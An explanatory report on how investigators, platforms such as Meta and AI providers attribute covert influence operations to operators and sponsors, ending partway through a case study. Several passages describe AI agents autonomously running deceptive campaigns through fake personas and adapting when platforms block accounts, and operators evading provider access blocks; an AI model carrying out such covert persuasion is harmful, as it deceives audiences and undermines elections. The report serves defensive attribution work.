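# Attributing autonomous AI influence operations to a responsible actor

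## What it means to attribute an influence operation

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shape opinion or politics that hides its origin, its sponsor or the coordination itself. Attribution means finding the party behind it and, sometimes, naming that party in public. Concealment separates these operations from ordinary campaigning. An embassy that argues for its government's position under its own name is practicing diplomacy, but if it pays a firm to make the same argument through two hundred invented local residents, it is taking part in an influence operation, even if every word is true. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) defines the term as any covert or deceptive effort to influence a target audience's opinions, regardless of who sends the message or whether it is true. Persuasion is only one of the aims it lists.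 Other operations try to rouse people who already agree, or to crowd out a story the operators dislike.

During the 2020 US election campaign, Democratic voters in several states received threatening emails in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right American group, telling them to change their party registration and vote for Donald Trump. Iranian hackers had sent them, according to the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), the declassified version of a joint assessment by US intelligence agencies. Anyone guessing from the emails' content would have been wrong about both the country behind them and the candidate it favored, since the agencies judged that Iran wanted Trump to lose.

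Organizations that police influence operations use their own terms for them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (CIB) for networks of accounts, pages and groups that work together under false identities to mislead people. Under its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, an operation qualifies only if false identities are central to it and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or look authentic. Meta calls it foreign interference when the operators are in a different country from their audience. Earlier versions of the policy also had a government interference category for CIB attributable to a government actor, but the current version does not. The remaining category depends on where the operators are, so Meta can apply it without knowing who is funding the operation.

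The European Union's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), uses a broader term, foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), for manipulative, intentional and coordinated behavior, by states or others and their proxies, that threatens political processes and values. The EEAS (2026) describes this behavior as "mostly non-illegal", and much of what investigators trace breaks a platform's rules but no law. When attribution is incomplete, the EEAS uses the term "information manipulation set" for a body of tools, resources and habits that analysts presume to come from one actor, whom they may not be able to identify. Of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025, the EEAS attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China, and tied nearly two thirds to neither. It cautions that its sample reflects where it looks, so these figures are not a success rate for the field, but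 they do suggest that attribution often stops short of naming a state.

In this report, the operator is the person or organization that sets up and runs the accounts. The sponsor orders, pays for or directs the operator, and may be a state or a private client. The Russian troll farm once called the Internet Research Agency shows why the distinction matters. According to the National Intelligence Council, it set up short-lived branches that used people in Ghana, Mexico and Nigeria who did not know what they were part of, while the troll farm probably took its direction from the Kremlin. Tracing a post to someone in Ghana would have revealed very little about who was responsible.

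An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. The term "operator" here means whoever set the agent running, never the agent itself.

### Four questions, and a case to try them on

Attributing an influence operation involves several questions that are better kept separate: which accounts belong together, who runs them, who directs or pays the people who run them, and whether a state is legally responsible for the operation.

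In an invented case, a small coastal country is about to vote on leasing its main port to a foreign company, and 300 accounts posing as dockworkers and their families argue for the lease. The platform notices that the accounts log in from the same few devices and are all inactive on another country's public holidays. It now knows the accounts belong together but not who runs them. A recovery phone number then leads the platform to the operator, a marketing firm in that other country. The firm sells influence-for-hire, which is covert influence as a commercial service for clients who stay hidden, and it invoices a shell company. Outsiders don't learn who the sponsor is until a year later, when leaked emails show that the shell company belongs to a businessman. He often has lunch with a trade minister whose government owns the company that wants the port.

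The lunch looks bad for the government, but it wasn't an instruction, and it doesn't settle whether the state is legally responsible. That depends on things like whether the state instructed or controlled the operation.

Investigators can also identify the responsible actor before they find the accounts. An intelligence service might overhear the minister ordering the campaign without knowing which accounts are carrying it out.

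People use "attribution" for at least three activities along this chain. Technical attribution uses evidence to link activity to machines, accounts and operators. Public attribution is a government's or company's decision to name the party it holds responsible. Legal attribution is a finding under legal rules that conduct counts as an act of a particular state. In the port case, the platform could do the technical work well and publish the firm's name, while the coastal country's government, which may want the lease, says nothing. Another government might accuse the minister's state on evidence that no court would accept. When people dispute whether an operation "has been attributed", they often mean different kinds of attribution.

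### What the study of cyber attacks contributes

Most of the theory of attribution comes from work on computer intrusions. In *Untangling attribution*, Clark and Landau (2010) responded to a proposal to rebuild the internet so that every packet of data would carry something like a license plate. They thought this would do little to stop serious attackers, who work through chains of other people's hijacked computers, and would considerably reduce privacy. Their more lasting point was that "the attribution problem" is several separate problems. The answer may be a machine, a person or a larger body such as a state, and which of these is useful depends on who is asking.

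Engineers fighting off a flood of junk traffic need the addresses of the attacking machines immediately but have little use for the owners' names. A prosecutor needs a person, plus evidence that will persuade a jury, much of which comes from search warrants and bank records. Diplomats and intelligence agencies may need to identify only the state, and their evidence doesn't have to hold up in court. With influence operations, too, the attribution needed depends on who will act on it. The platform in the port case can remove all 300 accounts once it knows they belong together, but a finance ministry needs a name before it can impose sanctions.

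Clark and Landau use "principal" for the person or entity ultimately accountable for an action, and hold that machines act only on behalf of a principal. They wrote this long before a language model could run a campaign. An AI agent that chooses its own targets and writes its own posts fits "on behalf of" less clearly, but as long as somebody gave it the goal, there is still a principal to identify.

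Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, similarly distinguishes the machine, the perpetrator at the keyboard and the adversary ultimately responsible, and tests the distinction on a deliberately difficult hypothetical case. Someone attacks a Defense Department computer in San Francisco through a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about it. George, a Chinese citizen and member of a Russian crime group, is controlling her machine from Greece. The group's boss, Sergey, recently had dinner with a friend in the Russian security service, who complained about some activity at a facility in San Francisco. Neither man mentioned hacking.

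Lin thinks a plausible case exists for blaming each of Greece, China, the gang and Russia. More forensic work on Karen's computer won't settle which of them is to blame. Finding George establishes who did it, but blame depends on motive and intent, and without agreed rules governments assign it partly by policy and political judgment. Lin grants that in practice, answering one question helps answer the others. A machine's location or keyboard language narrows the search for a person, and the person may lead to an employer.

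*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides the process of attribution into three layers. On the tactical layer, analysts work out the technical details of how the attack happened. On the operational layer, they piece together what it was, meaning its overall design and the profile of the attacker. On the strategic layer, they consider who is responsible and why, and what response would fit. Work can begin on any layer and move in either direction, since a geopolitical hunch may lead technicians to look for something they would otherwise have missed.

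Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, though people tend to treat a case as either solved or unsolved. Uncertainty usually grows as investigators move from technical questions to strategic ones, because a log file can show how an intruder got in but rarely why. It helps to widen the "aperture", an intelligence term for the range of sources investigators can bring to a case, because more technical detail alone won't resolve the uncertainty. When intruders got into the Pentagon, NASA and other American institutions in the late 1990s, investigators combined the digital traces with intercepts, human sources and even past overhead images of suspected buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. Together, these sources allowed them to attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

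Sometimes one person's carelessness connects the layers of an attribution. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, used registration data to match the online handle "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping, and then found Chen's photo albums. Details in the photos led him to a Chinese military building in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan find his evidence convincing, though they report that other leading security firms were more skeptical of research on personas.

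"Attributing Cyber Attacks", by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, argues that attribution "is what states make of it", meaning that governments decide how much effort a case deserves, mostly by the damage done, and when the answer is good enough to act on.

### How sure is sure enough to say

If attribution comes in degrees, the people who publish it need words for them. US intelligence agencies use two scales that readers often confuse: words such as "probably" for how likely a judgment is to be true, and levels of confidence for how good the basis for it is.

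The National Intelligence Council defines high confidence as a judgment based on consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps, few assumptions and little potential for deception, after analysts have considered the alternatives. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but too thin or poorly corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or dated, or that its sources are doubtful. The Council acknowledges that even a high-confidence judgment may be wrong. Deception is a particular concern when attributing influence operations, because an operator can plant a false flag, evidence meant to make the operation look like someone else's work. Private companies have also adopted the scale. Sophos, a security firm, defines high and moderate confidence in almost the same words.

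The 2020 election assessment has an example at each confidence level. The agencies had high confidence that Vladimir Putin authorized operations against Joe Biden's candidacy, in part because so many Russian state and proxy actors pushed the same themes. They judged with low confidence that foreign cybercriminals "probably" were not acting for a state. They disagreed about China. The main view, held with high confidence, was that Beijing considered trying to change the outcome but decided against it. The national intelligence officer for cyber had moderate confidence that China took at least some steps against Trump, and gave more weight to signs that Beijing wanted him out of office. Confidence labels therefore don't remove the need for judgment, and because the public version omits the underlying reporting, an outsider can compare the two views but has no good way to choose between them.

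An investigator can also be highly confident in an attribution and still acknowledge an alternative. In 2013, the security firm Mandiant attributed a long espionage campaign to a Chinese army unit. Lin recounts that Mandiant conceded one other possibility, that a secret and well-funded organization of Chinese speakers might have been doing the same work right outside the unit's gates. Few readers would find this likely, but Mandiant was right to publish it because it shows exactly what the evidence had not ruled out.

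### Why an influence operation leaves different evidence

The intrusion literature doesn't transfer whole. Lin's investigations begin when a computer misbehaves, and Rid and Buchanan's usually begin with an "indicator of compromise", such as a file or network address known to be malicious. An influence operation may supply neither. The posts appear on a platform that is working as designed, from accounts that anybody could have opened, and often there is no malware to take apart. (The line isn't clean: the Iranian operators of 2020 combined influence work with attempts on state election websites.)

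Unlike spies, influence operators want people to see what they produce, so outside researchers can collect the posts without access to anyone's network. But the platform keeps the login records that would link the accounts to devices.

Influence operations leave a different money trail from spam. Clark and Landau observe that spam is comparatively easy to trace because merchants have to identify themselves to get paid. Readers of a political post don't pay for anything, so any payment passes between the sponsor and the operator, out of the audience's sight.

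Successful propaganda spreads because people who sincerely believe it repeat it, and operators look for such people. The National Intelligence Council found that in 2020 a network linked to Russian intelligence used prominent Americans and media organizations to spread its claims about Biden. The people who repeat a claim will therefore include operators, paid helpers and believers, so agreement with a government's line is weak evidence of working for it. Under Meta's policy, when the company removes a network, it may leave uninvolved people and communities that the network tried to use on the platform.

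The damage from an influence operation is also harder to measure than the damage from a cyberattack. An attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012 disabled 30,000 workstations, and a government can use a number like that to decide how much investigation the case deserves. The US assessment of foreign influence on the 2020 election did not try to estimate how that influence affected the result.

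### Three levels of autonomy

"AI-run" can mean several things, and the meaning affects what an investigator can hope to find. In 2023, Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, to give an edge to propagandists-for-hire who automated their writing, and to make operations harder to discover, since a model can word each post differently. The use of AI, at least, has since been documented. In 2025, one in four of the incidents that the EEAS detected involved AI tools for producing or distributing content. That count would treat a single machine-translated article and a fully automated network alike, so this section distinguishes three levels of AI involvement, using the port campaign as the example for each.

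At the lowest level of autonomy, AI writes drafts and people make every decision about where and when to post them. The marketing firm's staff ask a chatbot for forty comments in the voice of a worried dockworker, pick the ones they like and paste them into accounts they manage by hand.

At the middle level, software runs a fixed pipeline. A script collects news about the port every hour, sends it to a model with a standing instruction, and publishes the results through the 300 accounts on a schedule. Nobody needs to operate the software, but it does only what its programmers specified. If the platform blocks half the accounts, it keeps using the rest until somebody rewrites it.

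At the highest level of autonomy, agents plan, post and adapt toward a goal that people have set. The firm tells them to raise support for the lease and gives them accounts and a budget. The agents decide which groups to join and which arguments to drop, and they change their approach when the platform blocks half the accounts. Investigators reported campaigns of this kind in September 2026. Somebody also has to supply the model. It may run on the servers of a provider that can log how customers use it, or it may be an open-weight model that the operator has downloaded and runs privately, so that no provider sees how it is used.

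One campaign can mix the levels. The firm might leave all commenting to agents but have an employee register each account manually on an office phone.

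## How social media platforms link accounts and name an operator

Most public attributions of influence operations begin inside a social media company, because the company can see which phones, network addresses and payment cards its accounts use. Investigators at Facebook (now Meta) first look for the operator and then try to tie that operator to a sponsor (Facebook, 2018). They identify the operator far more often than they establish a link to a sponsor, and a careful reader can usually tell from the wording of a finding how far they got.

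### From one lead to a network

Leads often come from outside the company. In July 2018 the security firm FireEye told Facebook about pages and accounts originating in Iran. OpenAI has passed leads to Meta more than once, including one about a fake youth movement in Ghana that appears in Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). Governments also send tips, which Facebook said it vets before responding. Meta also watches for the return of networks it has already removed, which is how it found people in China posing as Tibetan expatriates.

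A lead usually covers only part of a network. OpenAI's information covered a small part of the Ghana network, and Meta eventually removed 42 Facebook accounts, 33 Instagram accounts and a page. To find the rest, investigators look for things the known accounts share with accounts nobody has reported.

A shared device is among the best signs that accounts are linked, and only the platform can see it. If 300 accounts presented as different dockworkers log in from four phones, one operator is probably running most of them. Operators know that shared devices can expose them. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Iranian network aimed at African audiences whose operators used clean devices and proxy servers, which hide where traffic comes from, to minimize overlaps between accounts. The operators of another Iranian network, aimed at Azerbaijan, gave each of their invented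 media brands its own staff and devices.

Network addresses are weaker evidence. The platform logs the address behind each login, and an internet provider may know which customer was using it. But operators rent commercial servers or use other people's hijacked computers, so Facebook warned that knowing who owns an address usually isn't enough to identify the operator. Phone numbers have the same problem. One group of Russian operators registered accounts with numbers from the countries where their fake personas supposedly lived.

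Meta also sees who pays for advertising, though it publishes only the amounts and the currencies. The currency alone is weak evidence of who the operator is, since the people behind a fake Russian think tank paid for some of their ads in Guatemalan quetzales. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* that financial records are often the strongest evidence, because money is harder to disguise than content or behavior. These records are also the hardest to get, because platforms, payment companies and banks hold most of them, and outsiders may need a law enforcement agency to obtain them. Even then, a payment card identifies only the person who bought the ads, who may be a contractor.

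Outsiders can investigate an operation's websites better than any other part of it. Anybody can look up when someone registered a domain, which company hosts it and which other sites share its server, but it is hard to judge how much evidence a match provides. Smith and colleagues examined the website of the Foundation for Combating Repression, a Russian organization established by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Internet Research Agency (IRA). The site had a low-cost Russian registrar, an owner listed only as a private person, a free security certificate and a server address shared with about 1,700 other sites. The researchers accept that none of these details proves anything by itself, but argue that the combination adds confidence.

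The sites' shared technical traits probably add less evidence than they seem to. A trait that half of ordinary websites have can at most double the odds that a given site belongs to a campaign. Cheap registration, free certificates and crowded servers also tend to occur together, so an analyst who counts them separately may be counting one fact three times. In this case, the known connection to Prigozhin provides most of the evidence.

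Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, set themselves a stricter test after the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022. They were looking for replacement sites, and counted a site only if it matched known ones on at least two technical points, such as a server address and a Google Analytics code. The code is good evidence because it sends visitor statistics from several sites to one account, and somebody has to own that account. (A forger could paste the same code into an unrelated site, so it isn't conclusive either.)

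Posting patterns can connect people who share no equipment. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes freelance social media managers, mostly in eight African countries, who seemed to work independently. They ran identical or barely altered political ads, often within two days of each other, and disguised sensitive words in the same odd ways, writing Angola with a 4 and France with an @ sign. Matches this specific are much stronger evidence of a connection than a shared slogan would be. Meta concluded that the freelancers probably received their tasks from one source, through channels it couldn't see. Outsiders can spot such patterns in public posts, while the platform can also look at private groups and closed accounts.

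Anyone can examine a message and consider who gains from it, but this is the weakest kind of evidence. Facebook decided in 2018 not to comment publicly on states' political motives. It lacked the intercepts and human sources that intelligence agencies use to judge them.

### Ruling out innocent explanations

Each of these links can have a harmless cause. Real dockworkers might share the computer in the union hall, and a legitimate marketing agency manages many clients' pages from one office. Before naming anyone, investigators have to ask who else could have left the same traces.

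Facebook explained its reasoning in unusual detail on July 31, 2018, when it removed 32 pages and accounts and declined to say who was behind them. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was the obvious suspect because a known IRA account had been an administrator of one of the pages, and some of the methods matched what the IRA had done in 2016 and 2017. But contact with an IRA account didn't prove membership, since genuine political groups had interacted with IRA content before. The matching methods didn't prove it either, because Facebook and others had described them publicly and anyone could have copied them. The technical evidence, which Facebook gave to US law enforcement, wasn't strong enough to name an operator with high confidence.

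A detailed report on an operator's habits helps other investigators recognize that operator, but imitators can also copy the habits it describes. Matching methods are therefore weaker evidence once the methods are well known. Facebook put more trust in shared secrets. For example, two groups that both hold the same stolen, unpublished documents are probably connected.

### When to remove the accounts

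Facebook removed the 32 pages and accounts without naming their operator, because its rules prohibit the deception regardless of who commits it. Deciding when to act is harder. Chad Greene, then Facebook's director of security, wrote that his team would keep watching a sophisticated operator while the team was still learning from it, and remove the network once further analysis revealed little new. The team could remove amateurs sooner because it expected to find them again.

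Danger to a person overrides all these considerations, and an upcoming election can either hasten or delay a removal. Facebook hurried the July 2018 removal because an event was approaching. In other cases it might wait until shortly before an event, so that the operators have no time to regroup. Ending an investigation early to protect a vote may therefore weaken the attribution.

Platforms sometimes keep collecting evidence after they remove an operation's pages. In late 2024 Meta took down pages that posed as French but belonged to real users in Benin. The same people came back with fake and hijacked accounts and hid behind proxies and Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, but Meta had already observed them before they took these measures. It traced the operation to a Benin firm, Digited Consulting, banned it and sent it a cease and desist letter, but described the client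 as unknown.

### Frameworks for sorting the evidence

Analysts use several frameworks to organize such findings, most of which were not designed to identify who is responsible. The simplest, which the researcher Camille François proposed in 2019, separates actor (who is posting), behavior (how they do it) and content (what they post). Meta's rules on coordinated inauthentic behavior focus on behavior, so the company can act without knowing who the actor is.

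The online operations kill chain describes operators' behavior in chronological order, as they acquire accounts and domains, disguise them, evade detection, engage an audience and recover from takedowns. Meta uses it to find the earliest point where it could interrupt an operation and to share findings between teams. The sequence also helps explain why sponsors like freelancers. As Meta points out, platforms most easily catch people when they acquire and disguise accounts, and a local freelancer already has an established account that needs no disguise.

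DISARM is a catalog of about 391 behaviors that gives analysts in different organizations a shared set of names. It borrows cybersecurity's distinction between tactics, techniques and procedures, which Smith and colleagues illustrate with disinformation about a battle. Spreading the false story is the tactic, and passing off realistic video game footage as news is a technique. The procedure is the exact method, including the graphics settings, the game modifications and the route by which the clip reached mainstream media. A matching procedure is stronger evidence of who is responsible than a matching tactic, because many groups share a tactic but a procedure may be unique to one. Even so, Smith and colleagues say behavioral evidence alone rarely confirms an attribution.

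The framework built specifically for attribution comes from *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), published jointly by NATO's strategic communications center in Riga (NATO StratCom) and a European center on hybrid threats (Hybrid CoE). It uses three kinds of evidence. Technical evidence is the digital traces an operator leaves, behavioral evidence covers the operator's methods, and contextual evidence covers content, political setting and motive. Each kind can come from open sources, a company's proprietary data or classified intelligence. The framework is a grid of twelve boxes, with the three sources as rows, the three kinds of evidence as columns, and a fourth column for the legal and ethical question of whether to publish.

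In the port case, the shared devices would go in the technical and proprietary box. Arguments about who gains from the lease are contextual and open, and an intercepted call from the minister would be classified. Pamment and Smith fill in the grid for three imagined investigations, grading confidence as high, medium or low in many of the boxes. In the investigation led by a platform, a tip about accounts posting links to clickbait leads the platform to dozens of accounts that one user set up, and then to at least four related networks in the same country. Pamment and Smith grade the platform's technical and behavioral evidence "high" and the outside researchers' contextual evidence "medium".

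A company could publish a grid like that without disclosing any login records, but the grid doesn't include a rule for combining its entries. Palmertz, presenting an updated version, emphasized triangulating between kinds of evidence over relying on any single indicator. This is sensible, but analysts must still judge how much weight to give each kind.

### What Meta's phrases commit it to

Smith and colleagues list four degrees of precision in a public attribution. An investigator may be able to name only a country, individuals associated with an organization, an organization acting for a country, or, most precisely, the individuals who did the work, their employer, and the state it served. Meta's August 2026 report covers campaigns linked to one persistent Russian operation and nine other networks, and its attributions vary within the less precise part of that scale.

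| Meta's wording | Where it appears | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "originating in" a country | All nine case summaries | The activity came from there | Who the operators are and whom they work for |
| "links to individuals in Russia" | A network aimed at Hungary's election | Evidence connects the accounts to people there | What those people did, and for whom |
| "attributed this activity to Russian individuals" | A network aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, Libya and others | Those people were responsible | Their employer or sponsor |
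| "likely working on behalf of Russian individuals" | Freelancers behind a French and Spanish network | A probable client behind the operators | The client's name and any tie to a state |
| "attributed to ANO Dialog" | Campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova and others | A named organization was responsible | Who gave that organization its orders |

Meta chose the cautious third wording even though it had previously suspected some of those Russian individuals of ties to the IRA, which closed in 2023, and saw overlaps with a network it had linked to staged stunts in Germany and France. It named no successor organization. None of the nine summaries gives a confidence level of the kind intelligence agencies use, although "likely" appears in two of them.

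"Originating in" is the easiest phrase to misread. The network that Meta labeled as originating in France and Spain had 8 Facebook accounts, 24 pages and 6 Instagram accounts, and about 184,200 accounts followed the pages. Its operators built audiences in France and seven African countries with harmless patriotic ads, then showed them political posts that favored Russian interests. Meta found links to foreign freelancers and judged that they were probably working for Russian individuals to hide the network's origin. As evidence of the Russian connection, Meta reports that the operators shared ad designs with other known Russian operations at the same time. That suggests common direction more strongly than the pro-Russian messages do, but it doesn't identify a client. Meta has counted 53 networks from Russia since it began reporting. If Meta counts by the "originating in" label, it counted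 this network under France and Spain instead of Russia.

Meta labels another network as originating in Ukraine and Bulgaria, and the only person it reports finding is a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria. The network's 72 Facebook and 16 Instagram accounts promoted imitation local news sites in several languages, called for support for Ukraine's military and attacked politicians seen as pro-Russian. One cluster of accounts posted identical text in such quick succession that Meta suspected a script. Meta doesn't attribute the network to the Ukrainian government, though a reader could easily do so from these details. Its finding is consistent with one motivated person using software, or with an operation run for a client Meta never found.

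Pamment and Smith criticize this kind of language. Phrases such as "individuals associated with" can reflect political caution as well as gaps in the evidence, and readers can't tell which. They examined a database of 520 takedowns by Facebook, Google, YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, about two thirds of which came with a clear attribution. Public relations and marketing firms were the largest group of named culprits, at 21%, while governments made up 7%. Part of the reason is that platforms can see login data, which may lead to a PR firm's office, but not the contract or bank transfer that would identify the firm's client.

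### Doppelganger, the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog

The longest chain of attribution in Meta's reports concerns Doppelganger, a Russian operation named after its copies of real news websites. Meta first reported on it in September 2022, at the same time as the research groups EU DisinfoLab and the Digital Forensic Research Lab. Three months later, Meta attributed the operation to two Russian companies, Structura National Technology and the Social Design Agency (SDA), which the EU and the United States both later sanctioned. Meta also linked some of the activity to people associated with MGIMO, a Moscow university for international relations, and concluded that several groups of operators seemed to be involved.

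According to Meta, the US Justice Department later attributed early Doppelganger infrastructure to ANO Dialog as well as to SDA and Structura. ANO Dialog is a nominally autonomous non-profit that the Moscow city government founded in 2019. Meta itself then reported that Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog network had outsourced work to the same contractor and used similar chains of redirecting links to disguise where an ad would take the reader.

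The shared contractor alone would support only a suspicion, because a contractor can have two customers who have never met. The redirecting links add little, since they are a common trick and others could have copied Doppelganger's methods, which Meta has been publishing for years. The Justice Department's finding is stronger evidence because American prosecutors can obtain records that Meta can't. But platforms and law enforcement agencies exchange information about these cases, and outsiders don't know how much evidence the two findings share. If they share much of it, they shouldn't be counted as two fully independent confirmations.

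In 2026 the Doppelganger operation split into separate campaigns. Its mass-produced ads stopped in late January for more than a month, then returned in March with Hungary as a new target ahead of its election. Meanwhile, the organizations behind it started smaller campaigns that looked different. Meta tied one set of these to SDA, including 21 accounts and pages that promoted invented news brands to audiences in Ukraine and the EU. The ads used the same redirects and geographic filtering (showing a page only to visitors from chosen places) that Meta had documented in earlier Doppelganger activity.

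It attributed two other campaigns to ANO Dialog. One supported the Strong Armenia party before Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026. In the other, ANO Dialog worked with US-Media, a Russian PR firm, to run opinion polls with leading questions in Moldova and elsewhere, then advertised the results as trustworthy statistics. GLOBSEC, a think tank in Slovakia, had already exposed the fictitious research institute behind the Moldovan polls.

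Meta describes in some detail what these campaigns did but says much less about how it knows that ANO Dialog ran them. It also attributes them to an organization with state links, which is a weaker claim than saying that the Russian state ordered the work.

### How the Endless Mayfly attribution changed

Attributions can also become more precise years after the accounts are gone. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta updated its attribution of an operation that researchers call Endless Mayfly. It now attributes the operation to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), a propaganda group with close links to the Iranian government.

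The first Iranian network Meta removed was one FireEye had reported in 2018. Facebook said that year that it originated in Iran. Its operators had been active since 2013, mostly posing as news outlets and civil society groups under names such as Liberty Front Press. Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, called a related set of activity Endless Mayfly. Over the next seven years, Meta found more networks that resembled the first, and other companies found websites aimed at the 2024 US election. The update links these as parts of one continuous operation and names an organization behind it.

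Meta's evidence of continuity comes mainly from the operation's websites. For years the operators used a small Iranian hosting company and a narrow range of server addresses. In early 2024 many of the sites moved to new addresses at the same time, which showed that they were connected. The operators apparently moved them to avoid infrastructure that investigators already knew about.

The newer sites also shared plugins, a footer style and recycled analytics tags. Meta's investigators searched the public web for that combination and found it was extremely rare. The search led them to an Iranian web designer who had operated a core cluster of accounts in the original Liberty Front Press network. This is much better evidence than a cheap registrar or a crowded server, because few unrelated sites would match by accident, and it connects the first network to the 2024 election sites through one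 person.

The last step is harder to assess. Meta says several lines of evidence, from its own investigations and from public sources, point to IUVM. But the evidence it describes in detail links the networks to each other more clearly than it links any of them to IUVM. A web designer can work for more than one client, so the designer's reappearance doesn't by itself establish who was paying.

### What outsiders can check

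Meta publishes technical indicators from its investigations on the code-sharing site GitHub, including more than 6,000 for Doppelganger. For the Benin network, it lists the address of the operation's website and the name of its account on X, but gives only totals for Facebook ("16 accounts" and "6 Pages"). Outside researchers can use the list to find related activity elsewhere, but they can't examine the Facebook accounts or the login data that led Meta to Digited Consulting. Meta also warns that sharing an operation's links is not enough, without other evidence, to show that a user belongs to it.

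Outsiders can likewise check only part of the Endless Mayfly evidence. Old hosting records can show whether the websites moved together, and anyone who saved copies of the pages can compare their analytics tags. But outsiders largely have to rely on Meta for the claim that the designer ran part of the 2018 network.

In an interview with First Draft, *Facebook's ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns*, Alex Stamos said that almost no one but the companies has the technical data on such operations. This limited access shows in the 59 reports on influence operations, from 24 organizations, that Pamment and Smith reviewed. Nineteen made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, and another ten added evidence to an outside attribution. In one of the reports, Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, wrote that it couldn't independently verify a platform's attribution to Russian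 military intelligence. Few reports included a confidence level, and even unverified attributions often appeared as fact.

Platforms give some researchers advance notice of a takedown so that they can publish on the same day. Pamment and Smith think this makes the researchers dependent on the platform, which chooses them and suggests where to look, and they doubt that researchers in this position will contradict it. A report from these researchers that agrees with the platform's findings is therefore weaker confirmation than an independent discovery, such as GLOBSEC's exposure of the fake Moldovan institute.

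Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold detailed evidence. Publishing it would help operators avoid detection, and the records include the personal data of ordinary people whom an operation drew in. Pamment and Smith accept that platforms will never release much of this evidence, though they think the companies exaggerate what privacy law forbids. They ask platforms instead to explain their methods and confidence levels clearly.

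Outsiders now have more difficulty checking platforms' conclusions. Smith and colleagues report that platforms restricted researchers' access to data in 2024 and 2025. They also expect organizations connected to Russia's influence apparatus to challenge removals in court, where a platform might have to defend a conclusion based on evidence it has never published.

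## What AI companies can see of an operation

A platform usually notices an influence operation after the operation's accounts have started posting. The provider of an AI model may have evidence from weeks earlier, because operators use models to plan campaigns as well as to write posts. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic publish cases like these. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations, some of which the company stopped before they built an audience.

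If the marketing firm in the port case used a chatbot, the chatbot's provider might have the client's brief because an employee uploaded it for a summary. It might also have the instruction to write like a tired dockworker and the Friday report to the boss on how many comments went out. The platform would have only the comments and the login records of the accounts that posted them. But the provider wouldn't know whether anybody read the comments, or even whether the firm posted them.

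### What operators type

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign in defense of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out someone else's instructions, which required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate a different set of instructions, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan. A social media platform can show that accounts act together, but here OpenAI could read the instructions. OpenAI connected the Pakistani activity to a for-hire actor but named neither the actor nor the client.

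Planning documents require more caution to interpret. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, had ChatGPT edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The same user outlined other campaigns, the most ambitious of which had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these proposals, so they are evidence that the network was willing to sell such campaigns, but not that anyone bought one.

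Some users tell the model who they are. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the people behind three accounts registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. But they repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and roles. Some of their documents had an institution's branding in the footer, and public sources corroborated the identities of several of the people. Anthropic concluded that they worked in or for three named Iranian state propaganda institutions. People who want a document their boss can use have little reason to mislead a chatbot, but outside corroboration still matters because an operator who expects investigators to read the logs has a reason to lie.

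The provider can't see what happens to text after the user copies it out. To find out, its investigators search for the same words online, as any outsider could. In the Rybar case, one prompt produced a batch of seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. One had over 150,000 views and another had 57. The exact matches leave little doubt that the text came from the ChatGPT user, but OpenAI couldn't confirm how it reached those accounts. X's login records might show whether one person ran all six accounts or somebody distributed the text to six people.

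Operators also split their work among several models. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that made videos with other companies' AI tools. Anthropic identified a single actor in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, whose fake-news program had Claude write 15 image prompts per batch. Claude couldn't generate images, and Anthropic thinks the prompts probably went to other companies' models. In such cases each provider holds only part of the record, and none of them may have the part that identifies the operator.

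### The International Burke Institute, clue by clue

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts promoting the International Burke Institute (IBI), a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the clues in enough detail to judge each one separately.

The users wrote their ChatGPT prompts in Russian and mostly asked for comments in English, which then appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. The language of the prompts narrows the list of suspects only a little, because millions of people outside Russia speak Russian. But the users also told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. That instruction is much better evidence of deception than the language of the prompts, and readers of the comments could not have seen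 it.

OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, and the users connected through VPNs. This is consistent with their being in Russia, but people elsewhere use VPNs too. OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, but it doesn't say whether account data, such as a payment or a login without the VPN, supported that judgment.

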